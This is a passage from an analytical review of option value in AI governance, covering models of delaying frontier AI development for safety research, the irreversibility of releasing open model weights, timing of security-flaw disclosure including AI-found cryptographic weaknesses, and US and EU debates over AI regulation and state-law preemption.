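where h is the monthly hazard from running the current model, k is the hazard from each unit of progress to a stronger one, and v is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. If S stays the same, slowing down is harmful, because people spend more months exposed to each model and still face every step of progress.

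The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. The deadline allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late. The minimum time needed for safety research then follows in four steps:

- Without safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, catastrophe within a month would be 94 per cent likely.
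- Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
- With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17.2 months.
- The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 months of full-speed development and the 12 months of permitted delay.

If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, it takes more than 30 months and no rule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The 57 per cent figure is optimistic because it assumes the company spends everything on safety research, which would leave nothing for developing the final model. The calculation also leaves out the hazard from progress itself.

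### Learn first, then catch up with more compute

Gan's main policy, learn-then-replay, meets both the risk limit and the deadline if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. For the first 12 months, the company spends all its compute on safety research. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original 18-month schedule with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50 per cent. The other 87.5 per cent goes to further safety research.

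At the minimum productivity, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Gan compares this with 75 per cent at full speed, but that figure assumes fully productive research. If research were only 69 per cent as productive, the full-speed risk would be about 88 per cent. With fully productive research, learn-then-replay would reduce the risk from 75 to 2 per cent.

Under learn-then-replay, customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, but the total loss is modest because AI is much more useful in the later years. Gan's figure does not account for the chance that a catastrophe ends the services. With that chance included, full speed would on average deliver less than a third of their five-year value, and learn-then-replay about 85 per cent, assuming fully productive research.

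A more practical problem is that Gan assumes compute keeps doubling regardless of the rule. A company with no customers for two and a half years would need outside funding to buy the additional chips. If its compute stopped growing, following the original schedule would still use half of it, leaving less for safety research.

Better evidence could reduce the loss of services. If the government knew that research was fully productive, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start. Customers would then receive about 39 per cent of compute during the catch-up phase and lose 4.1 per cent of five-year services, though the risk would be 8 per cent instead of 2. In learn-then-replay, the government fixes the length of the first phase in advance. It would gain some quasi-option value if it could measure progress during that phase and end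 it early.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard is by itself a weak limit on total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

### Which results depend on guesses

Gan's main inputs are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project's example, which the group calls highly uncertain. The group supposed that full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk, that its risk-cap system would reduce the risk to about 40 per cent, and that China would need about a year to catch up. To work out how productive safety research is, Gan also assumes that the risk-cap system can be treated as a 12-month pause at the start.

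Everything else depends on that estimate of productivity, but nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. If the group had assumed that the pause would leave the risk at 59 per cent or more, no rule could keep both promises at the same ceiling under Gan's equations. Learn-then-replay works only if the pause would reduce the risk to about 53 per cent or less.

The next table shows how productive research must be in other cases, where 1 is the level Gan assumes. The rows for shorter leads and for an unchanged ceiling come from applying Gan's formulas to new inputs.

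| Case | Minimum for any rule | Minimum for learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Rival catches up in 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Rival catches up in 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Half of early safety knowledge fails on the strongest models | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Full-speed risk is 10%, ceiling lowered to match | 0.57 | 0.69 |
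| Full-speed risk is 10%, ceiling unchanged | 0.21 | 0.32 |

A lower starting risk makes no difference if the government lowers its ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stays the same, the final model's risk has to be halved only about twice, which takes six months of research instead of 17. This matters because Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. If development takes 36 months, the promises are easier to keep, but the loss of five-year services rises from 13 to 43 per cent.

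The 1.07 in the fifth row is the most worrying figure. Learning first depends on methods developed for today's models still protecting people from much stronger ones. If half of that protection disappears, the plan fails even when research is as productive as Gan assumes. (The 0.49 beside it is too low, because the minimum for any rule ignores the fading.)

### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, but slowing down early works better in Gan's scenario. Gan simulated several rules, adjusting each one to use exactly 12 months of delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 per cent risk. A minus sign means the rule raises the risk.

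| Rule | Gan's scenario | Research half as productive | Research three times as productive by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 34.7 | 63.2 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −20.8 | 65.0 |
| Older models only for capability research | 6.8 | −6.4 | 18.9 |

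The risk ceiling does badly in the first column because the company runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling at about month 13, and it has built little safety knowledge by then. If research is weak, the company then spends many months with a dangerous model while its safety knowledge hardly improves. In the third column the ceiling does best, as the AI Futures Project would expect, because research is most productive near the end.

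These figures come from a simple version of the ceiling in which companies react only when they reach it. A company that anticipated the ceiling could start its safety research earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what a well-designed ceiling would achieve. But it shows why the purpose of a delay matters more than its length. A pause that sends all compute to customers reduces the risk by 12 points, while a pause of the same length that moves research compute to safety reduces it by 55 points.

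### When somebody else can move first

Gan's model sets a deadline but doesn't include the rival, so a delay of 11 months does no competitive harm and a delay of 13 misses the deadline. In reality, a lead shrinks gradually and nobody knows its exact length. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. If China could catch up in four months instead, learn-then-replay would fail even if research were as productive as Gan assumes.

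Like Pindyck's firm with a rival about to enter its market, a company that cares only about being first may preserve nothing by waiting. For society, the value of waiting depends on whether the rival would be more dangerous. Suppose that a company could launch now with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, or work for another year and reduce the risk to 10 per cent. During that year, a rival has a chance q of launching first, with a risk r. Waiting is safer when

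q(r − 0.10) < 0.20 − 0.10.

If the rival's risk is also 20 per cent, waiting is never the more dangerous choice, whatever the rival's probability q of winning. If the rival's risk is 30 per cent, waiting is safer only if q is below 50 per cent, and if it is 60 per cent, q must be below 20 per cent. Above these thresholds, waiting is more dangerous because it makes a riskier rival too likely to win.

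This reasoning can leave everyone worse off if they all follow it. Suppose two companies each put their own risk at 20 per cent and the other's at 60, and each expects the other to launch soon. Both will rush, though each would prefer that both wait, which would lower the risk to 10 per cent. At least one of them must be wrong about who is more dangerous. An agreement under which each waits only while the other does would protect both, provided each can check that the other is waiting.

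Somebody would have to write these industry-wide rules, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether it should be the industry itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed everyone could help the leader stay in front. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, still responded favourably, which suggests they didn't see the proposal merely as a way to protect Anthropic's lead. Their support doesn't answer Karpf's objection, though, because the largest companies may all gain from rules that burden newcomers.

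### Brakes that can also do damage

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes a broader case for restraint. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that making AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the research. People who accept that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, but who oppose being able to slow down, have no plan for those cases. Carlsmith therefore puts most weight on "building the brakes", so that people could slow AI development if stronger evidence showed that they needed to.

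This is an argument from option value, and it is easier to accept than an argument for slowing down today. People who think the danger is small may still want the ability to slow AI development later, since they would have to use it only if the evidence changed. But it must work when they need it. Regulators can track large numbers of chips more easily than new algorithms. As algorithms improve, chips outside regulators' control can do more, so restraint may hold for only a limited time.

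Carlsmith also warns that restraint could make things worse. An international system might concentrate power over AI in a few hands, especially if it also decides when development may resume. Countries that hold back could lose ground to authoritarian governments. A clumsy slowdown could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith worries that progress could build up during a pause and then arrive all at once.

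The last danger depends on what happens during the delay. In Gan's model, extra compute makes a pause safer even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company uses the compute to catch up quickly. In that case, an early 12-month pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points. But the model assumes that a step forward is equally dangerous at any speed. If rapid progress is more dangerous, the extra compute could make the pause harmful.

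Concentrated power would be the hardest of these effects to reverse, because the people who hold it could block any change. Carlsmith still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible, and is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones.

### A delay that Anthropic chose

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has already delayed some of its own work without waiting for a law. According to Parekh, it put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is about 12 per cent of the 12-month delay that Gan's deadline allows. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. A company acting alone has reason to choose the shorter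 wait, because its competitors do not have to wait at all.

Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below its initial price the week before. Investors showed no sign of alarm, but they were reacting to a delay of weeks and to proposed laws that would also restrain Anthropic's competitors, and they might react very differently to a year without customers.

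## Releasing model weights and security findings

Anthropic could have ended its training delay at any time. But a company that publishes a model's weights, or the details of a flaw in widely used software, can't take them back, because other people have copies. A developer that withholds weights mostly hopes to find out whether releasing them is safe, while someone who withholds details of a flaw already knows the flaw is dangerous and wants to give people time to fix it.

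### Copies that nobody can recall

A model's weights are its trained parameters, which are numbers stored in files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the company that made it. Developers who release weights often withhold the training code and a clear description of the training data, so *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses the term "open weight" rather than "open source".

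A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can block a customer, add a filter, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. If it stores the weights after withdrawal, it can also bring the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. After an open release, the company cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. Its licence may forbid harmful uses, but the company cannot cut off a user's access for ignoring the licence, and users can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards.

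The effects of a release may still fade, because most people stop using an old model once better ones exist. But someone who wants help with a dangerous task needs only a good enough model, and one that is good enough today will be good enough in five years unless defences have improved.

Many of the benefits of releasing weights also come from the fact that a release can't be undone. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a supplier, and no supplier can take the model away or raise its price. Researchers can study its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Several firms can host it and compete on price. After Meta released its Llama model in early 2023, developers produced many variants. While a developer delays a release, people go without these benefits, and the loss falls mainly on researchers,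 small firms and countries that can't build such models themselves.

Investors seem to regard open and closed releases differently. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-run US bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for the median closed model and rose by about as much for the median open one. These figures come from the paper's simplest calculation, and they can't show which kind of release is better for society.

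### Releasing a model in steps

Openness is a matter of degree. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reproduces a scale that the AI researcher Irene Solaiman proposed in 2023. It runs from fully closed models through gradual or staged release and controlled access, for example through a company's servers, to models whose weights and data anyone can download. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) scores openness between 0 and 1 to study how it affects developers' revenue. A continuous score does not show that openness becomes irreversible once outsiders hold the weights. Until then, the company can still restrict access again.

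It therefore makes sense to gather evidence during the reversible steps. OpenAI tried a related approach with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 it described the model but published only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

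By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own version of the full model, trained in August with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept a model of that kind from the public for only about six months. The evidence OpenAI gathered was also limited, since people who found little harmful use for a small model might have found more for a large one. But the delay had few drawbacks, and OpenAI used the time to work on ways of detecting text the model generated.

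*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks of open weights and prepare to act on it, but impose no restrictions for the time being. The report considered marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. Its policy leaves the government free to restrict future models but can't affect those already published, so it works only if danger grows gradually enough for people to anticipate the next model's dangers from the last one's.

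Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release the models.

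This kind of test is better evidence about the risk of releasing weights than ordinary use of a closed model is, because customers who use a model through a company's servers can't retrain it freely. But it shows only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025. Other people will be able to retrain the same weights with better methods in later years, so a reassuring result becomes less reliable with time.

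### Patches, pivots and debt

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) treats AI releases as real options on a "release ladder" with two rungs, which are kinds of upgrade rather than degrees of openness. One is a patch, a cheap change that the company can easily undo, such as a price change or some extra training. The other is a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to undo.

In the model, the company privately tracks a score for its technical condition and reputation, which drifts up and down at random. It patches when the score falls to a lower trigger and pivots when the score rises to an upper one, and it waits in between. Each change moves the score to a target. At a trigger β, waiting and acting are equally good:

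V(β) = V(z*) − K,

where V is the company's value at a given score, z* is the target and K is the cost of the change.

The company also stops publishing test results shortly before each change, so that a stray result can't shift its public reputation. Buhai recommends allowing such quiet periods if they are short and announced in advance, because buyers would lose almost nothing. For open weights, though, this advice would leave outsiders with the least new information just before an irreversible release.

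One might expect debt to push a company into releasing too soon. In Buhai's model, debt doesn't affect patches as long as the company stays clear of default and any new owner could make the same patch at no extra cost. It can affect pivots, but Buhai concludes that it can only postpone them. The total value lost because of debt is at most

E[e^(−rT)φ],

where T is the time until default, r is the interest rate and φ is the most a new owner would have to pay to make whichever change is harder. If φ is $100 million, r is 5 per cent and the only danger is a one-in-five chance of default in five years' time, debt can destroy at most about $16 million. Buhai infers the direction of the effect from this limit, but a limit on the size of a loss doesn't establish that the loss comes from delay.

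The model therefore gives no reason to think that debt hurries companies into publishing weights, but it doesn't rule this out either, because it leaves out competitors and harm to outsiders. Its main recommendation is to reduce φ by building systems that engineers can easily roll back. That helps with a pivot that stays on a company's own servers, but no new owner could buy back every copy of published weights.

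### How much one developer's delay buys

GPT-2 was an early sign that a developer's caution is worth less when others can soon release something similar. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. Epoch AI used different measures for the two estimates, so the gap may have narrowed less than they suggest.

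The number of developers that release open weights has also grown. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models after Meta did, and that Google and OpenAI eventually followed.

The lag of open models behind closed ones indicates how long a frontier developer can keep a new ability out of general circulation by not publishing its weights. For a developer with a less advanced model, the relevant measure is how soon another open model will match it, and withholding the weights protects nobody if one already does.

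Traeger's example can show what this does to the value of waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, acting now was worth 1 and waiting for a full answer was worth 1.35. Suppose that the act is releasing a model, and that there is a chance q that somebody else publishes an equivalent one before the evidence arrives. Society then gets the original gamble a period late, which is worth 0.9. Waiting is therefore worth

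1.35 − 0.45q,

and it is better than releasing now if q is below about 78 per cent. Competition reduces the quasi-option value from 0.45 to 0.45(1 − q), but the loss from delay stays at 0.10.

A developer has less reason to wait if it counts the effects of its own release but ignores those of a competitor's. Such a developer values waiting at only 1.35(1 − q), so it releases at once if q is above about 26 per cent. When q is between 26 and 78 per cent, society would gain from a delay that the developer won't choose.

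The table shows q for different waits if the hazard rate of a competing release is constant. The last column gives the longest time for which waiting for evidence is still worthwhile for society, with the discount factor held at 0.9 throughout.

| Average time until an equivalent open release | Chance within 3 months | Chance within 6 months | Chance within 12 months | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
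| 3 months | 63% | 86% | 98% | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 39% | 63% | 86% | 9 months |
| 12 months | 22% | 39% | 63% | 18 months |

The average time until the first release shortens quickly as more developers become able to release. If three developers would each take a year on average, independently of one another, the first release comes after four months on average. A laboratory study that takes a few weeks is still worth doing before a release, but a developer acting alone gains little by waiting two years to see how AI affects society.

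### Time to repair a flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw in widely used software usually tell its maintainers before they tell the public. This gives the maintainers time to fix the flaw while few attackers know about it. But someone else may find the same flaw and exploit it while users don't know they need protection.

A simple model shows when secrecy should end. Let s be the rate at which owners repair vulnerable systems while the details are secret, and p the faster rate after publication. Others rediscover the flaw at a hazard rate of h per month, and whoever knows about it attacks. Another day of secrecy is harmful if someone has already found the flaw, because attacks continue while repairs are slow. Its benefit is that the owners who make repairs that day escape the attacks that would follow publication, which would otherwise last 1/p months on average. The harm and the benefit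 are equal after T months, when

1 − e^(−hT) = s/p.

The left side is the chance that somebody else has found the flaw by then. If repairs are half as fast in secret as after publication, the details should stay secret until that chance reaches 50 per cent. The table shows how long that takes.

| Speed of repair in secret, compared with after publication | Rediscovery takes 6 months on average | 12 months | 24 months |
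|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months | 8.3 months | 16.6 months |
| 80% | 9.7 months | 19.3 months | 38.6 months |

If AI finds flaws faster than people repair them, a backlog of reported flaws builds up. Whether that favours earlier publication depends on the cause of the backlog. If maintainers are ignoring private reports, publication may force them to act, so s/p is low and secrecy should be short. If they are already working as fast as they can, publication helps attackers without speeding up repairs. Then s/p is close to 1, and it is better to keep the details secret and pay for more maintainers. Attackers never exploit most unrepaired flaws, so not all of them are urgent.

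Better AI also shortens the time before someone else rediscovers a flaw, which reduces the advantage of finding it first. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an August letter in which more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found

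On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the US government. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies had already described the discoveries on 2 December as no "immediate and widespread threat".

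The two companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. But they and the government told the public that the weaknesses existed and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer systems are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses.

In the secrecy model above, a public warning without the details increases s, the speed of repair, while giving attackers much less help than full publication. It probably increases h too, because other researchers learn from it that there is something to find. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published the details of other cryptographic weaknesses in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Those weaknesses affected no systems in use, so there was little to repair first.

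Replacing encryption takes much longer than installing a software update. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems moving sooner. Many organisations with less money and expertise will probably need longer. Replacement also won't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already stored, which it may be able to read once the old encryption fails. Waiting for firmer evidence before replacing encryption therefore also risks irreversible harm.

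Two companies found weaknesses within the same few months, so a third could plausibly do so soon. It would be stronger evidence of rapid rediscovery if both had found the same weaknesses, but they have not disclosed whether they did. Their experience is also a poor guide to how long developers with less capable models would need to find such weaknesses.

### Should the research itself stop?

The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for US code-breaking and for protecting classified networks. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

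Accounts differ on whether all the companies paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement announced no pause. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Faisal (2026), *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, all three leading US companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and limit commercial users' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses.

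One advantage of a pause over secrecy is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposes slowing research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. But she argues that no country or small group of companies can contain mathematical discoveries, so slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making them. Systems also earn trust by surviving serious attempts to break them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that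 interest.

Both sides have a point, and much depends on which systems the research would test. Governments have already told people to replace the vulnerable systems. Finding further weaknesses in them might make replacement more urgent but would probably not change the decision to replace them, and each finding could be stolen. Such findings would have little quasi-option value, so pausing this part of the research should do fairly little harm.

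Research on the replacement systems is worth much more, because many organisations have yet to install them. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that the move to new systems is the best possible time for AI to become good at testing cryptography. If researchers find a weakness before an organisation adopts a system, the organisation can change its plans rather than risk having to replace its encryption a second time.

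Anthropic published research of this kind on 30 November, about lattice-based cryptography, a leading foundation of the new systems. Goldwasser judged that the new attack would need astronomically large quantum resources to threaten systems in use today, and welcomed the work as a reason to choose stronger designs and settings now. A pause that covered both old and new systems would delay such warnings until they were harder to act on.

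## Laws that are hard to undo: early regulation, preemption and sunset clauses

A law is in principle much easier to undo than a release of model weights, because a legislature can repeal it. But repeal takes time and votes, and by then firms have spent money on compliance that they can't recover. Some writers therefore argue that governments should wait before passing laws on AI. But going without a law can also become hard to change, and both sides of the dispute appeal to option value.

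### The argument for waiting to legislate

Technology often changes faster than the law, which lawyers call the pacing problem. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market US think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that waiting is often the best response when this gap widens. Regulators have a real option, because they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are.

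The argument requires laws to be hard to undo, which Rinehart assumes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) offers some support for this assumption, arguing that regulation is harder to change than people expect and that governments have been bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill.

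Waiting does less harm if existing law already deals with the worst problems. Rinehart points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that relate to AI, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers. But authorities mostly use such powers after harm has occurred, which is too late if it is permanent. Rinehart also argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if there is still time to act.

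Rinehart counts future flexibility as part of the value of a new regulation, although regulating now gives up some of that flexibility. The essay also has no estimate of what people would lose while legislators wait, so readers can't use it to decide whether a particular law should be delayed.

### What people build while there are no rules

Waiting to regulate preserves a choice only if legislators can still make it later. Without rules, firms design products that later rules might prohibit, customers come to depend on those products, and investors pay prices that assume no new costs. All three groups then have a reason to oppose a law. In August 2025, investors and AI executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to fight what they saw as excessive state regulation. But they were responding to laws that states had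 already proposed, so earlier laws might have provoked the same opposition sooner.

A small model can include both kinds of stickiness. Suppose that a law is needed with probability p, in which case it brings a benefit b each year, and that otherwise it does harm c each year. After one year everybody learns which is true, and whatever legislators then do lasts for another W years. Let r be the chance that they repeal a harmful law and e the chance that they manage to enact a needed one. Legislating now is better than waiting when

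pb − (1 − p)c + W[pb(1 − e) − (1 − p)c(1 − r)] > 0.

The terms before the bracket are the law's expected value in its first year. The bracket compares the yearly loss from a needed law that never passes with the yearly loss from a harmful law that nobody repeals. If the odds are even and b equals c, the condition reduces to r > e. Legislators should then act now if repealing a mistaken law would be easier than passing a needed one.

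The difficulty of repealing laws therefore doesn't alone settle whether to regulate early, because the committees and votes that protect a bad law from repeal also block new laws. How hard a law is to pass or remove depends much on who would gain from it. A law that burdens a few large companies and protects a scattered public may be easier to weaken than to pass, while one that large companies like may be very hard to remove. Rinehart gives the example of Meta, which supports federal rules on children's apps, probably because one federal law would carry less legal risk than many state laws and lawsuits.

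### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

In the United States, the dispute has centred on preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In 2025, a provision that Republicans in Congress added to a budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

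Like Rinehart, Winter and Bullock want to avoid overregulation, but they conclude that the moratorium would have destroyed options. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so it probably would not have lifted the moratorium early or replaced state laws with a federal one. They know of no earlier case in which Congress barred nearly all state laws on an emerging technology before deciding how to regulate it federally. They would wait until it is clear which state rules are too burdensome, then preempt those. They would also pair preemption with federal rules on the same subject, for example replacing state transparency duties with a federal one.

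The length of a ban matters more than in proportion. Suppose that decisive evidence that states should regulate arrives at a constant hazard rate h, and that nobody lifts the ban early. During a ban of T years, states will then spend on average

T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h

years knowing what to do but being unable to do it. (Here e is the usual mathematical constant.) For short bans this grows roughly with the square of T, because a longer ban makes it more likely that the evidence arrives before it ends and also leaves more time to run when it does.

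| Average time until the evidence arrives | Years lost under a 3-year ban | Under a 5-year ban | Under a 10-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 years | 0.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 years | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

In the middle row, a ten-year ban is a little over three times as long as a three-year ban but takes away more than seven times as many useful years. The table assumes that evidence arrives equally fast with or without state laws, which favors bans because some of that evidence would come from observing those laws in practice.

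Later proposals called for shorter and narrower preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It applied to laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

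A short ban can become a long one, though. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. If Congress renewed a three-year ban on AI laws twice without looking at the evidence, the 0.7 years in the middle row would become 4.8.

### Where preemption stood at the end of 2026

After the moratorium failed, the White House tried to reach a similar result without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a statement that federal law overrides state laws such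 as Colorado's where they conflict.

None of these steps is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. At the end of November, Congress had still not passed a law to settle the question.

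The next president can easily revoke an executive order. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and officials then abandoned a proposed rule that would have made developers report on their most advanced models. But a temporary order can have lasting effects if states change their laws in response.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act while under pressure. The act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the main duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already postponed the law once and businesses had long opposed it.

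Congress is most likely to take up the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would stay in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of floor preemption.

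A floor leaves states the option of stricter rules but not looser ones. It suits a country whose lawmakers worry more about regulating too little than too much. Firms would still face different rules in different states, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as stricter. That might be hard if a state required more audits but less publication than the floor does.

### What different state laws could teach

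People who oppose preemption often describe the states as laboratories, where researchers can compare the effects of different laws. This works better for some AI laws than others. If Colorado requires employers to test hiring software and Utah doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to job applicants in the two states. They can't do this for rules on how companies train frontier models, because the same few companies offer the same models in every state. A strict rule in California changes the model that people in Texas use, so there is no unaffected group to compare against.

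This suggests preempting rules on development sooner than rules on use, which is roughly the distinction the FRONTIER Act makes. Even for development, people can learn from one state's law whether companies can comply and what compliance costs. California and New York both require frontier developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. People learn little more from a second such law, but it also adds little to companies' costs if one document satisfies both laws.

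People learn much less from a law if legislators change it before it takes effect. Colorado's original Act showed how much opposition such duties provoke, but it can't show whether they would have reduced discrimination.

Winter and Bullock call worries about a burdensome patchwork of state laws reasonable but almost purely hypothetical, because states hardly regulate frontier AI development yet. The burden is less hypothetical for companies that use AI in hiring, lending or health care, which may have to adapt to rules in dozens of states. Large companies object to a patchwork most, but it may favour them because they can spread legal costs over more customers than small companies can.

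### Europe legislates first and postpones later

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Council and the European Parliament added one before the final text appeared in July 2024. The Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems and relies on technical standards to explain how companies can meet them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

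By then the EU had postponed the duties. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) made it law about eight months later. The regulation delayed duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. It took effect six days before the first of the old deadlines.

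The EU can evidently revise its law faster than the idea of sticky regulation would suggest, but postponing a duty that nobody has yet had to obey is the easiest kind of revision. The amendment's stated reasons are that standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Lawmakers had learned about their own preparations, not about how dangerous the systems were. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

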